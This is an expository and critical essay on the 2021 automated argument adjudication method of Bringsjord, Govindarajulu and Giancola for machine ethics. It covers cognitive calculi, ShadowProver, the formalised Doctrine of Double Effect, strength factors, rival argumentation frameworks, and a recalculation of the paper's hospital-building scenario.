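# Automated argument adjudication for ethical problems among multiple agents: the work of Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Giancola

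## The logic-based approach to machine ethics behind the work, up to 2020

Machine ethics is a field of artificial intelligence that tries to build machines that can judge whether an action is right or wrong. In the logic-based approach, researchers write an ethical principle and a description of the situation as formulas in formal logic, then run a program that tries to prove that a proposed action satisfies the principle. Automated argument adjudication extends this method to cases where a machine depends on conflicting reports from other machines.

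Suppose a commander has several sensors searching for a bomb. One reports that the bomb is in a warehouse, another reports that it is not, and a third gives no verdict on the warehouse but reports that another place is likely. The commander has to act before anyone can work out which sensor is right. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) proposed an artificial agent, the "adjudicator", that receives such reports, works out what to believe and how strongly, and applies an ethical principle to the result.

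All three authors worked at the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning Lab, part of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. Selmer Bringsjord's programme there dates back at least to *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006). Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu led much of the later work. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), which proposes software that locks a gun when firing it would be unethical, credits him with leading "on many fronts" over the previous six years. He built a planner called Spectra and ShadowProver, the theorem prover the lab uses for ethical reasoning. He was also first author of the lab's formal version of the Doctrine of Double Effect and corresponding author of the adjudication paper. Michael Giancola was working with the lab by October 2019, when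 he and Bringsjord lectured on the programme in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019).

The US Office of Naval Research funded much of this work, partly through a joint project with Brown and Tufts universities on moral reasoning in robots. The RAIR Lab illustrates that project with a robot that has a duty to help every injured soldier and finds two of them but only one health pack. At a minimum, the robot should not freeze and help neither soldier.

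### Logicist AI and cognitive calculi

Textbooks describe an artificial agent as computing a function from what it perceives to what it does. In logicist AI, the agent does this by automated reasoning over formulas. Camera input has to become a formula before the reasoning starts, and the chosen action comes out as a formula, which other software turns into movement. Bringsjord and colleagues think logic suits ethics in particular because ethicists state their principles in declarative sentences, and whether an act is obligatory or forbidden depends on which of those sentences are true.

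Bringsjord and Govindarajulu later drew the stronger conclusion that it is mathematically impossible to automate machine ethics by machine learning alone, in their part of a joint position paper, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues (2023). The declarative form of ethical principles is not enough to establish this, because a system might learn to apply a principle stated in words without proving anything.

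The lab's formal tool is the cognitive calculus, which consists of a formal language and a set of inference rules for getting from some formulas to others. The language extends first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") with operators for mental states. The lab's main calculus, the deontic cognitive event calculus, has operators for knowing, believing, desiring, intending, perceiving, communicating and being under an obligation, along with a vocabulary for events and their effects over time. The 2021 paper uses a much smaller one, μC (micro cognitive calculus), with operators for belief and common knowledge. In μC, B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes statement φ at time t. These operators nest:

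∃t < now : B(john, now, B(mary, t, holds(raining, t)))

This means "there is a time t before now such that John believes now that Mary believed at t that it was raining", or more briefly, "John believes now that Mary believed it was raining". An adjudicator needs to represent nested beliefs like this one because it relies mostly on what other agents believe.

Mental states need their own operators because ordinary logic lets one name replace another whenever both refer to the same thing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, illustrate the problem with a murder case. An agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe owns the knife. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, a theorem prover can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent knows that Moe is the killer,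 which contradicts the assumption that the agent does not know this.

Logicians usually define such operators through possible worlds: an agent believes a statement when it is true in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs. The lab has rejected this approach since its first cognitive calculus. In what Bringsjord and colleagues describe as a kind of surgery, they take a logical system with a language, inference rules and a semantics, delete the semantics, and add rules for the mental operators. The meaning of B is then whatever the rules allow one to do with it. The main rule in μC is that if an agent has come to believe certain statements, and those statements together prove φ, then the agent believes φ from then on.

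Their argument for this is mostly about knowledge. They want an agent to know something only when it believes it because of a proof or argument, and defining knowledge as truth across possible worlds leaves out that justification. They also argue that mathematicians reason by natural deduction without using a formal semantics. Under their belief rule, an agent still believes every consequence of its beliefs, however remote, which is a common criticism of possible-worlds accounts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that people are not like this and say that the idealization fits organizations and strategic actors better.

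A logic is sound when its rules prove only what its semantics makes true, and complete when they prove all of it. A cognitive calculus has no separate semantics to compare its proofs with, so Bringsjord and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to describe one as sound or complete. They soften this at the end of the same appendix, writing that hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) can take over the role of a semantics. They allude to theorems that μC is sound and complete in that setting but do not give them. Decidability still makes sense without a semantics, and μC is undecidable. It contains first-order logic, so by Church's theorem no program can determine, for every formula, whether μC proves it.

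The drawback of the approach is that nothing outside the rules justifies them. Researchers can discover that a rule about belief is bad by noticing that it leads to conclusions nobody would accept.

### The Four Steps and ShadowProver

Bringsjord and Giancola opened their lecture with the worry that motivates the programme, that a powerful, autonomous and intelligent agent is dangerous. The lab addresses this worry with a method it calls the Four Steps.

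1. Choose an ethical theory, for instance a form of utilitarianism, divine-command ethics or virtue ethics, and write it in a cognitive calculus. The lab does not insist on any one theory, only that it settles how notions such as "obligatory" and "forbidden" apply to actions or states of affairs.
2. Automate the reasoning, so that a program can find proofs that an action is or is not ethical.
3. Build that reasoning into the robot's operating system.
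4. Put the operating system into a physical robot.

The operating-system step is the most distinctive. In a 2015 chapter, *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require an "ethical substrate", a layer between the robot's sensors and motors and all of its higher-level software. Every higher-level module must go through it. Putting safeguards only on the modules that look dangerous would be quicker, but a module nobody worried about could still do harm. The lab says the substrate guarantees that the chosen theory stays in force. But the guarantee depends on having formulas that describe the situation correctly, and when a robot's sensors conflict, it is unclear which formulas do.

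ShadowProver carries out the automation step. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) compares it with two simpler designs. Treating "believes" and "knows" as ordinary predicates is fast but leads to the contradiction about Moe. Encoding all the rules of the calculus inside first-order logic is accurate but can be very slow. ShadowProver instead replaces each formula that contains a mental operator with a single meaningless symbol, its "shadow", and gives the result to an ordinary first-order prover, which cannot substitute names inside a symbol that has no parts. If that prover fails, ShadowProver applies the rules for the mental operators to the original formulas, reasons forward inside each agent's beliefs, adds any new formulas this produces, and tries again. It repeats this until it finds a proof or has nothing new to add.

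Govindarajulu and colleagues left for future work a proof that the algorithm is sound and complete relative to a core set of inference rules, meaning that it finds the proofs the rules allow and only those. These properties can be defined without semantics, so they differ from the soundness that the lab dismisses for the calculi.

### The Doctrine of Double Effect

The principle that the lab has automated most thoroughly is the Doctrine of Double Effect. According to the principle as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* presents it, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result is sometimes permissible even where causing the same harm as a means to that result would not be. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned it into conditions that a program can check. In the numbering of the 2021 paper, an action complies when:

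- ρ1: the action is not in itself forbidden;
- ρ2: its net goodness exceeds some positive threshold γ;
- ρ3: the agent intends only the good effects;
- ρ4: the agent intends none of the bad effects;
- ρ5: the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

The 2017 paper states a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but does not formalize it because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The formal version also loosens ρ3. The agent must intend at least one good effect, and ρ2 must still hold without all the other good effects.

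Under the doctrine, whether an action is permissible depends on the agent's intentions as well as the action's benefits. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Its action fails the test, while the other car's identical action passes. Checking a machine against the doctrine therefore requires access to what it intends and what it treats as forbidden, so a complete black box cannot be verified.

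They tried the clauses on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person, and in the other, the agent can stop it by pushing a third person in front of it. Each death counts as −1, and γ is 0.5. The two cases differ only on ρ5. To test that clause, the program removes every formula that mentions the things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. Without the third person, switching still saves the two, but in the pushing case there is nobody to push and the two die. Switching therefore complies and pushing does not. ShadowProver took less than half a second to reach each verdict on ρ5. They call this definition of a means "far from perfect", and it becomes unintuitive when the two effects share an object, as when a bat hits a window and the window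 breaks.

The formula in clause ρ2 goes through each moment up to a chosen horizon, adds the utility of the states that the action brings about and subtracts the utility of the states that it ends. A death that the action prevents is neither brought about nor ended, so the printed formula does not show how the two saved lives enter the total. The authors simulated each case with and without the action, which suggests that they meant to compare the two futures.

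All of this assumes that the agent knows the facts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say openly that their formalization has no way of handling uncertainty.

### Strength factors

The lab's remedy appeared the same year in *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord 2017), which attaches a whole number from 1 to 5 to each belief, on a scale taken from the epistemologist Roderick Chisholm. One motive was that studies show laypeople have trouble with raw probabilities, and "beyond reasonable doubt" is easier to explain than 0.93. The operators in this paper's version of μC are belief and perception; the 2021 version has common knowledge instead of perception.

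The scale rests on a relation of reasonableness between attitudes. An agent can believe φ, believe its negation, or withhold, which means believing neither.

| Level | Name | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Acceptable | Withholding φ is not more reasonable than believing φ |
| 2 | Some presumption in favor | Believing φ is more reasonable than believing not-φ |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Believing φ is more reasonable than withholding φ |
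| 4 | Evident | φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and the agent is certain of anything more reasonable to believe |
| 5 | Certain | φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to believe |

Level 2 compares believing with disbelieving, and level 3 compares believing with withholding. Someone who hears a weak rumor that a shop has closed may find it more reasonable to believe the rumor than to disbelieve it, but most reasonable to withhold judgment. That person has reached level 2 but not level 3. The authors prove that a belief at any level also counts as a belief at every lower level.

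Chisholm left reasonableness undefined, and a program cannot work with an undefined relation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define it in three ways, depending on what the agent has available:

- If both statements have probabilities, the more probable one is more reasonable.
- If at least one has no probability but the agent can prove both from its background knowledge, the one with the cheaper proof is more reasonable. Cost could be the length of the proof or the time needed to find it.
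- If at least one has no probability and the agent cannot prove them both, the more reasonable statement is the one nearer to what the agent knows. Distance here is the smallest change to the agent's knowledge, by adding and removing statements without creating a contradiction, that would make the statement provable.

By the distance test, "it rained last week" is more reasonable than "the moon is made of cheese" even if both are false.

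There is a gap between these definitions and the scale, because the system assigns probabilities to plain statements about the world, whereas the levels compare attitudes. The authors say, naturally enough, that believing the more probable of φ and not-φ is more reasonable. But withholding is not a statement with a probability, so probability alone cannot determine when a belief has reached level 3.

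Their example of level 3 uses distance. A detective knows that Alice or Bob committed a murder, that the owner of a certain gun did it, and that Alice owned the gun at an earlier time. To conclude that Alice is guilty, the detective only has to add the assumption that she still owned it. To conclude that Bob is guilty, the detective has to add some event, such as a sale, that transferred the gun to him. The addition needed for Alice is simpler, so there is some presumption (level 2) that she did it. If the detective is certain that the gun never changed hands, Alice's guilt is beyond reasonable doubt (level 3), because it follows with no additions, while withholding judgment would mean altering what the detective knows.

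A conclusion takes the strength of its weakest premise. Perception produces beliefs at strength level 5. An agent may combine premises only if their strengths are close, by default no more than two levels apart.

The authors use that limit to deal with the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, an agent is certain that some ticket will win. It also has reason to believe that any given ticket will lose, and hence that none will win. On their account, the agent believes at level 5 that some ticket will win and at level 2 that none will, and the three-level gap stops it from combining the two beliefs into a contradiction.

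This works only if the rule applies to the highest level at which the agent holds each belief. Otherwise the agent could count its certain belief as a level 2 belief, as the theorem about lower levels allows, and the gap would disappear. This stricter reading also blocks the step from "each of these tickets will lose" to "no ticket will win", because that step combines level 2 beliefs with the agent's level 5 knowledge of which tickets exist. The agent still avoids the contradiction, but one step earlier than in the published solution.

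Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present the system as a work in progress. They leave open which probability function, which measure of proof cost and which measure of distance to use. One of the harder problems they list is how to efficiently find the smallest change to an agent's knowledge. Their definitions grade a belief using only the agent's own information, and the 2021 paper replaced these definitions with a version for several agents.

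## The 2021 method for judging conflicting reports

*Paladyn*, a journal of behavioral robotics, received the adjudication paper on 7 May 2020 and published it online on 15 July 2021, among a group of articles on roboethics. Meanwhile, Bringsjord, Giancola and Govindarajulu (2020) discussed a related case in *Toward Defeasible Multi-Operator Argumentation Systems*, a talk recorded for a conference at Aarhus University. A jet had crashed in Sweden, killing both pilots, after its instruments gave inconsistent readings of its orientation. They formalized the case in OSCAR, a reasoning program by the philosopher John Pollock, which quickly found a partial solution to the pilots' dilemma. They then sketched a more expressive calculus to address OSCAR's limitations. In the 2021 paper, the conflict is between separate agents, and an ethical decision depends on who is right.

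### Stating the problem

Bringsjord and colleagues begin with background knowledge, Γ, and a description of the situation, Σ. An ethical principle, ρ, determines whether it is ethically correct for agent a to perform action α at time t. An ethical problem is then the question of whether Γ and Σ together prove ρ(a, α, t). Depending on the principle, "ethically correct" could mean permissible or obligatory.

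One of their examples is a utilitarian principle, on which an action is obligatory if and only if it produces the most happiness of all the options open to the agent at that time. Because μC has a belief operator, the same format can express a version on which the action is obligatory if and only if the agent believes that it produces the most happiness. The two versions can give different verdicts when the agent is wrong about the consequences.

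This definition covers more than ethical dilemmas, which the authors set aside. They add that a logicist agent could resolve a dilemma only if it could already adjudicate between incompatible arguments.

The next step divides ρ into clauses ρ1 to ρk, so that ρ holds exactly when every clause holds. A formula can be divided like this in infinitely many ways, and the authors want the one that matches how people state the principle in ordinary language. For the Doctrine of Double Effect, the clauses are the five conditions ρ1 to ρ5. The division lets an agent report on only the part of the principle it has evidence about. For example, a radar operator may know something about how many people an explosion would kill but nothing about what the commander intends. It also lets the adjudicator reject an action if one clause fails, though every clause must hold for it to approve one.

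Each agent believes some of the clauses, denies others, and may have no view on the rest. It may even believe both a clause and its negation, which the authors allow in order to represent faulty sensors. The task is to compute from these beliefs whether the adjudicator should believe ρ.

### The rules for belief

μC has the usual rules of first-order logic and two more for its mental operators. The belief rule, with ⊢ for "proves", is:

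If an agent a believes φ₁, …, φₘ at times t₁, …, tₘ respectively, all earlier than t, and φ can be proved from φ₁, …, φₘ, then a believes φ at t.

Under the other rule, if φ is common knowledge, then any agent believes that any other agent believes that φ, and so on through any number of agents.

Neither rule lets the adjudicator infer φ from "the radar believes φ". If it believes that the radar believes there is a bomb, it can draw conclusions about the radar, but it can't conclude that there is a bomb. It needs the strength levels to make that inference.

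They also need a way to represent an agent with no opinion. The paper keeps the earlier definition of withholding:

W(a, t, φ) means ¬B(a, t, φ) ∧ ¬B(a, t, ¬φ)

The two mental rules only add beliefs, so the adjudicator cannot use them to show that another agent lacks a belief. It has to get that information from its background knowledge.

### Comparing attitudes across agents

In the 2021 system, an agent judges how reasonable a belief is from what it believes about other agents, whereas in the 2017 system it used its own probabilities, proofs and knowledge. Bringsjord and colleagues explain this informally as a head count. Other things being equal, an agent finds φ more reasonable than ψ if it believes that more agents believe φ than believe ψ.

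Their formal definition is different. Let Θ and Ω each stand for either believing or withholding. Then Θ toward φ is at least as reasonable as Ω toward ψ when the adjudicator believes the following:

∀aᵢ (Ω(aᵢ, t, ψ) → ∃aⱼ Θ(aⱼ, t, φ))

In words, for every agent that has attitude Ω toward ψ, there is an agent that has attitude Θ toward φ.

Suppose drones A and B believe that a bomb is in the warehouse and drone C believes that it is not. A head count would favor belief two to one. The formal definition instead matches each agent with one on the other side, and it doesn't require a different match for each agent. A and B can both be matched with C, so disbelief is at least as reasonable as belief. C can be matched with either A or B, so belief is also at least as reasonable as disbelief. The result is a tie, and would be even with a thousand drones against one.

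The formula is equivalent to "if anyone has attitude Ω toward ψ, then someone has attitude Θ toward φ". A head count would need a formula that matches each agent with a partner of its own. The simplest example, with one drone on each side, doesn't show the difference because the formula and a head count both give a tie.

The four strength levels build on this comparison:

| Level | Condition for agent a to believe φ at this level |
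| --- | --- |
| 1 | a believes that at least one other agent believes φ |
| 2 | Level 1 holds, and a finds believing φ more reasonable than withholding φ |
| 3 | Level 2 holds, and a finds believing φ more reasonable than believing not-φ |
| 4 | a believes that every agent believes φ |

The 2017 scale had five levels, and its levels 2 and 3 used these two comparisons in the opposite order. The change affects how the scale rates weak evidence. If someone finds believing a rumor more reasonable than disbelieving it, but neither more nor less reasonable than withholding judgment, the old scale puts them at level 2. The new scale puts them at level 1 at most, if "more reasonable" is meant strictly.

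The authors describe levels 2 and 3 with the words "more reasonable", but they introduce the relation as "at least as reasonable". Besides the head count, the formal definition can therefore be applied in two ways, using either "at least as reasonable" or "strictly more reasonable", which means that the comparison holds in one direction and fails in the other. The table gives the highest level that φ reaches on each reading when three agents report to the adjudicator and none of them contradicts itself.

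| Reports on φ | Head count | Formal definition, "at least as reasonable" | Formal definition, "strictly more reasonable" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 believe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 believe, 1 denies | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 believe, 1 withholds | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 believes, 2 deny | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 believes, 1 denies, 1 withholds | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 believes, 2 withhold | 1 | 3 | 1 |

On the "at least as reasonable" reading, levels 1, 2 and 3 are equivalent, because level 1 already guarantees that somebody believes φ, and that one believer can be paired with every agent that withholds or denies. On the strict reading, level 3 requires that no agent withholds or denies. This is unanimity, so level 3 is the same as level 4. Only the head count gives four distinct levels.

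So Bringsjord and colleagues probably intended the head count, but it also has odd results. When one agent believes φ and two deny it, φ reaches level 2 because nobody is withholding. Not-φ reaches level 3 at the same time. In the 2017 system, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imposed a consistency condition that prevents an agent from holding a statement and its negation at the same level. The 2021 definitions have no such condition, and with one believer and one denier, φ and not-φ both reach level 2. Bringsjord and colleagues also don't set a level at which the adjudicator should treat a clause as settled.

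The levels also don't account for how reliable each agent is or whether agents share a source of error, so three drones with the same defective camera count as three believers. The adjudicator's own evidence has no role. If the adjudicator can prove φ from its background knowledge but no other agent believes φ, then φ does not reach even level 1. The phrase "other things being equal" may be meant to cover these cases, but nothing in the definition corresponds to it.

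### Seven requirements

Bringsjord and colleagues want more from an automated reasoner than these definitions. They list seven desiderata. The reasoner should:

- d1: withdraw conclusions over time when new information undermines them;
- d2: resolve inconsistencies where it can, and otherwise tolerate them and keep reasoning;
- d3: use values beyond true, false and unknown, including probabilities and strength factors;
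- d4: work with arguments that have an internal structure of individual inferences;
- d5: use explicit inference rules, deductive or not, that a machine can check;
- d6: reason about what agents know, believe, desire, perceive, communicate and feel;
- d7: attempt problems that no program can solve in every case, such as whether a given formula is provable in first-order logic.

The inconsistencies in d2 include an agent believing both φ and not-φ. A subtler example is ω-inconsistency, where a theory proves separately for each number that it lacks some property, but also proves that some number has that property.

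Nested belief lets the adjudicator tolerate conflict between other agents. It can accept both "A believes φ" and "C believes not-φ" without contradicting itself.

Conflict within a single agent is harder to handle. In first-order logic a contradiction proves everything, so by the belief rule a sensor that believes φ and not-φ believes every statement. The same rule causes a problem for d1. Any statement proves itself, so an agent that believes φ at noon still believes φ at one o'clock. If it has changed its mind in between, it now believes both φ and not-φ, and therefore every other statement. An appendix to the paper gives a richer calculus whose belief rule has an extra condition, apparently to stop agents from reasoning with contradictory premises. That would keep the agent from believing everything, but it would still hold the old belief.

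The authors put most weight on d4 and d5 when they compare their work with other people's. Under d4, a reasoner can inspect an argument step by step. Suppose one sensor detects no explosive residue and argues that, because bombs always leave residue, there is no bomb. Another sensor has an X-ray image of what looks like a bomb in a sealed case. A reasoner can detect that the sealed case undermines the premise about residue only if it has access to the steps, rather than just the labels "argument 1" and "argument 2". Under d5, each step must also fit a stated pattern, so that a program can accept or reject it mechanically. This applies to reasoning by analogy as much as to deduction.

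The strength levels depend on which agents believe φ, deny it or withhold judgment, not on this structure, so an agent with a ten-step proof counts the same as an agent with a guess. The adjudicator uses structured reasoning earlier, when it works out what each report implies about a clause of the ethical principle.

### OSCAR, Dung and value-based frameworks

Pollock's OSCAR is the rival system the authors admire most. A user gives it a list of statements, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and a formula to try to establish. The strengths are not probabilities, which Pollock rejected for this purpose. OSCAR builds arguments for and against the formula, and a stronger argument can defeat a weaker one. Pollock held that an agent should believe the conclusions of undefeated arguments.

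Bringsjord and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that OSCAR fails d4 and d5 because it has no inference schemata "whatsoever" for its inductive arguments. *Perceptual Reasoning*, a paper from Pollock's website, presents reason-schemas for defeasible reasoning and reports that they run in OSCAR. Bringsjord and colleagues also mention Pollock's "coarse-grained" schemata shortly before denying that there are any. They could still object that the schemata are too coarse to justify each step.

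Their objection under d6 is better. Pollock describes OSCAR's defeasible reasoner as built on a reasoner for first-order logic, and treating "knows" as an ordinary first-order predicate leads to the contradiction about Moe and the knife.

Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation, from 1995, leaves out the contents of arguments and records only which ones attack which. A set of arguments is admissible if none of its members attack each other and the set counterattacks every outside argument that attacks a member. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, illustrate this with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, so the argument that Nixon was a pacifist and the argument that he was not attack each other. The most cautious of Dung's standards accepts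 neither argument, while more permissive ones allow either but not both. Two sensors that contradict each other would produce the same stalemate.

Bringsjord and colleagues argue that this approach fails d4 because something can count as an argument in Dung's sense without containing any inferences. They make the same criticism of research on "argument aggregation", which combines the views of several agents but treats each argument as a single point. They chose the term "argument adjudication" to distinguish their work from that research. They also reject the assumption, common in software based on Dung's ideas, that resolving a conflict means selecting a set of arguments that don't attack one another.

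Dung's theory can also be used with arguments that have internal structure, though. Liao and colleagues built such arguments for a robot that cares for elderly people. Each argument is a tree of rule applications that starts from stated assumptions, and one argument attacks another by concluding the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. They then apply Dung's standards to decide which arguments to accept. The d4 objection works against using Dung's theory alone, which people who work with structured arguments don't do.

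Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks, from 2003, extend Dung's scheme by having each argument promote a value, such as life or property. An attack can fail if its target promotes a more important value. Bringsjord and colleagues call this impressive but fault it under d4 too, because it inherits Dung's notion of an argument. In practice, it also would not replace their adjudicator, because ranking life above property can help a commander decide what to do about a bomb but not determine which sensor is right about its location.

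### Is the contrast with ASPIC+ fair?

ASPIC+ is the hardest of the rivals to dismiss because its arguments have internal structure. Modgil and Prakken (2014), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, distinguish strict rules, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from defeasible rules, whose premises create only a presumption in its favor. "If the radar shows movement, presume that someone is inside" would be a defeasible rule. When arguments conflict, ASPIC+ can use explicit preferences to decide which attacks succeed. The framework descends from Pollock's work and, as Modgil and Prakken explain in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, uses Dung's theory to evaluate the resulting arguments and defeats.

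Bringsjord and colleagues write that using defeasible rules is "directly at odds" with d5. They say that in their own approach, a correct inference by analogy that follows its schema is "watertight", just as *modus ponens* is (the rule for inferring ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ").

I think this confuses whether a machine can check that a step follows a rule with whether the rule guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. An inference by analogy can follow its schema and still have a false conclusion, so it too creates only a presumption. ASPIC+ defines a defeasible rule as a formal pattern that leads from certain formulas to another formula, which a program can check as easily as a deductive step. ASPIC+ therefore doesn't violate d5 by having defeasible rules. If anything, d1 calls for something like them, since a reasoner that withdraws conclusions must first have drawn some that were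 open to defeat.

A cognitive calculus comes with particular rules for belief and other mental states, whereas ASPIC+ is a general framework whose users choose the logical language and the rules. In principle, someone could therefore use the rules of μC as strict rules in an ASPIC+ system. Such a system would also have an explicit account of how one argument defeats another, which the four strength levels lack.

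## The hospital-building scenario, worked through and checked

Bringsjord and colleagues apply their method to one case, in which a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital building to prepare an attack on civilians. Because the building was a hospital, there may still be civilians inside. The squad has to decide whether to destroy it, and uses drones and a wall-penetrating radar to find out who is there. The devices give conflicting results, so an adjudicator has to work out whether the strike would comply with the Doctrine of Double Effect.

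### Turning the doctrine into a question about the building

The authors narrow the problem to clause ρ2, which requires the strike's net utility to exceed the threshold γ. They take ρ1 to hold because blowing up a structure is not generally forbidden in itself, unlike using biological weapons. Clauses ρ3 and ρ4 concern the intentions of whoever carries out the strike, which the sensors can't detect. They say that prior knowledge of causes and effects can decide ρ5, but omit the details.

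Clause ρ5 is harder to check. The authors list loss of life among the possible bad effects, and destroying the building would prevent the attack at least partly by killing the people planning it. If those deaths count as a bad effect, they are a means to the good one, and the strike fails ρ5 whatever the sensors detect. One could reply that the attackers' deaths aren't bad in the relevant sense, or that destroying their weapons would be enough to stop them. The verdict in this case doesn't depend on settling this question, because ρ2 fails anyway, but a verdict in favor of a strike would depend on it.

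To connect ρ2 with what sensors can detect, the authors ask whether there are people inside who are planning an attack and no civilians inside:

∃p (Inside(p, building) ∧ PlanningAttack(p)) ∧ ∀p (Inside(p, building) → ¬Civilian(p))

They then assign a utility to the strike for each possible finding.

| Finding | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers inside and no civilians | γ |
| No attackers inside | 0 |
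| Civilians inside, with or without attackers | −γ |

Clause ρ2 requires a utility greater than γ, but the best possible finding gives exactly γ, so as written, no report could make ρ2 true. This error is easy to fix by raising the top value a little or changing "greater than" to "at least", and the rest of the scenario makes sense only with some such fix.

The utilities are also very coarse. One civilian among fifty attackers gives −γ, and so do fifty civilians and no attackers. The scenario assigns one of three values directly from who is in the building, without using the general formula for ρ2.

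### The four reports

The high-altitude drone scans the building first and detects nobody. It is a state-of-the-art device built for such scans, and it knows this about itself, so it concludes that the building is empty. An empty building contains no attackers, which makes the utility of the strike 0 and ρ2 false. The adjudicator therefore believes that the drone believes ρ2 is false:

B(adj, t₁, B(hdrone, t₀, ¬ρ2))

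Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Giancola say that the adjudicator derives this "using background information". For the drone itself to believe that ρ2 is false, it must also know what utility follows from an empty building. The common-knowledge rule of μC could give it this knowledge if every agent shares the table of utilities.

Next, the squad sends a low-altitude drone for a closer look. Somebody walking through a doorway triggers a bug, and the drone reports that the person is both inside and not inside the building. The adjudicator concludes that this drone withholds on ρ2.

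A soldier then uses the radar, which detects two people near a desk who seem to be assembling a weapon. The radar agent infers that they are planning an attack and are therefore not civilians. The adjudicator concludes that the radar believes ρ2.

Finally, the squad patches the low-altitude drone and sends it back. It sees through a window that the men are civilians and that the supposed weapon is a car engine. The adjudicator concludes that the repaired drone believes ρ2 is false.

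The authors publish the adjudicator's strength of belief that ρ2 is false after each report.

| Time | High-altitude drone | Low-altitude drone | Radar | Strength of "ρ2 is false" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t₁ | ρ2 is false | not yet considered | not yet considered | 3 |
| t₂ | ρ2 is false | withholds | not yet considered | 2 |
| t₃ | ρ2 is false | withholds | ρ2 is true | 1 |
| t₄ | ρ2 is false | ρ2 is false | ρ2 is true | 3 |

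At t₄, the adjudicator believes at level 3 that ρ2 is false, so it concludes that destroying the building is not permissible.

That is surely the right answer if the repaired drone is right. But the scenario is an easy test, because the evidence for the strike is never strong. By a head count, belief in ρ2 itself never reaches level 3, so a squad with the simple rule "don't strike unless ρ2 reaches level 3" would have held its fire throughout. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Giancola give no case in which the adjudicator approves an action.

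### Recalculating the strengths

The published strengths don't follow from the published definitions. The table below compares them with a recalculation that is not in the paper. The second column shows how many agents deny ρ2, how many withhold judgment on it and how many affirm it. A tie in the head counts does not make believing more reasonable.

| Time | Deny / withhold / affirm | Published | 2021 levels, head count | 2021 levels, formula as written | 2017 order of levels 2 and 3, head count |
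| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t₁ | 1 / 0 / 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| t₂ | 1 / 1 / 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| t₃ | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| t₄ | 2 / 0 / 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The head counts differ at t₂, when one drone denies ρ2 and the other withholds judgment. Under the 2021 definitions, a statement reaches level 2 only if believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgment. The count is tied at one each, so "ρ2 is false" stays at level 1. The older scale of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead requires believing the statement to be more reasonable than believing its negation. Nobody affirms ρ2 yet, so "ρ2 is false" reaches level 2, which matches the published result.

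As written, the formula always puts the negation of ρ2 at level 3, because the high-altitude drone denies ρ2 throughout, and its denial is enough however many other agents withhold judgment or disagree. From t₃ onward, the radar's affirmation of ρ2 is enough in the same way, so the formula also puts ρ2 at level 3. The adjudicator would then believe ρ2 and its negation equally strongly, both at t₃ and when it gives its verdict.

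The most likely explanation is that the authors worked out the scenario with head counts and the 2017 order in mind. Their wording for levels 2 and 3 matches the symbols beside it, so the discrepancy isn't just a misprint in one formula.

The 2017 order also suits the scenario better. Suppose one sensor denies ρ2. Under the 2021 order, "ρ2 is false" is at level 1 if the other sensor withholds and level 2 if it affirms ρ2, so a sensor that withholds weakens the belief more than one that contradicts it. The 2017 order reverses these levels.

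All the columns also depend on which agents count for level 4, which requires every agent to believe the statement. At t₁, only the high-altitude drone has reported, and it believes that ρ2 is false. If only agents that have reported counted, the level would be 4. The published level, 3, follows only if the silent agents are included when checking for unanimity but not counted as withholding.

None of this changes the final verdict, since every column has 3 at t₄. But anyone who implements the method from the printed definitions won't reproduce the published results.

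### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The final level of 3 depends on a two-to-one majority. The two agents in the majority both believe ρ2 is false, but their reasons can't both be true at the same moment. The high-altitude drone believes nobody is in the building, and the repaired drone believes civilians are in it.

The radar and the repaired drone disagree about ρ2, but both detect people inside. So either the high-altitude drone missed them, or they entered after its scan. Either way, its report is not useful evidence about the building at t₄, yet the adjudicator still counts it.

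Without it, the final count is one agent against one. By a head count, "ρ2 is false" then falls from level 3 to level 2 under the 2021 definitions, or to level 1 under the 2017 order if each level also requires the one below it. In both cases, ρ2 reaches the same level as its negation, so the adjudicator has no basis for a verdict.

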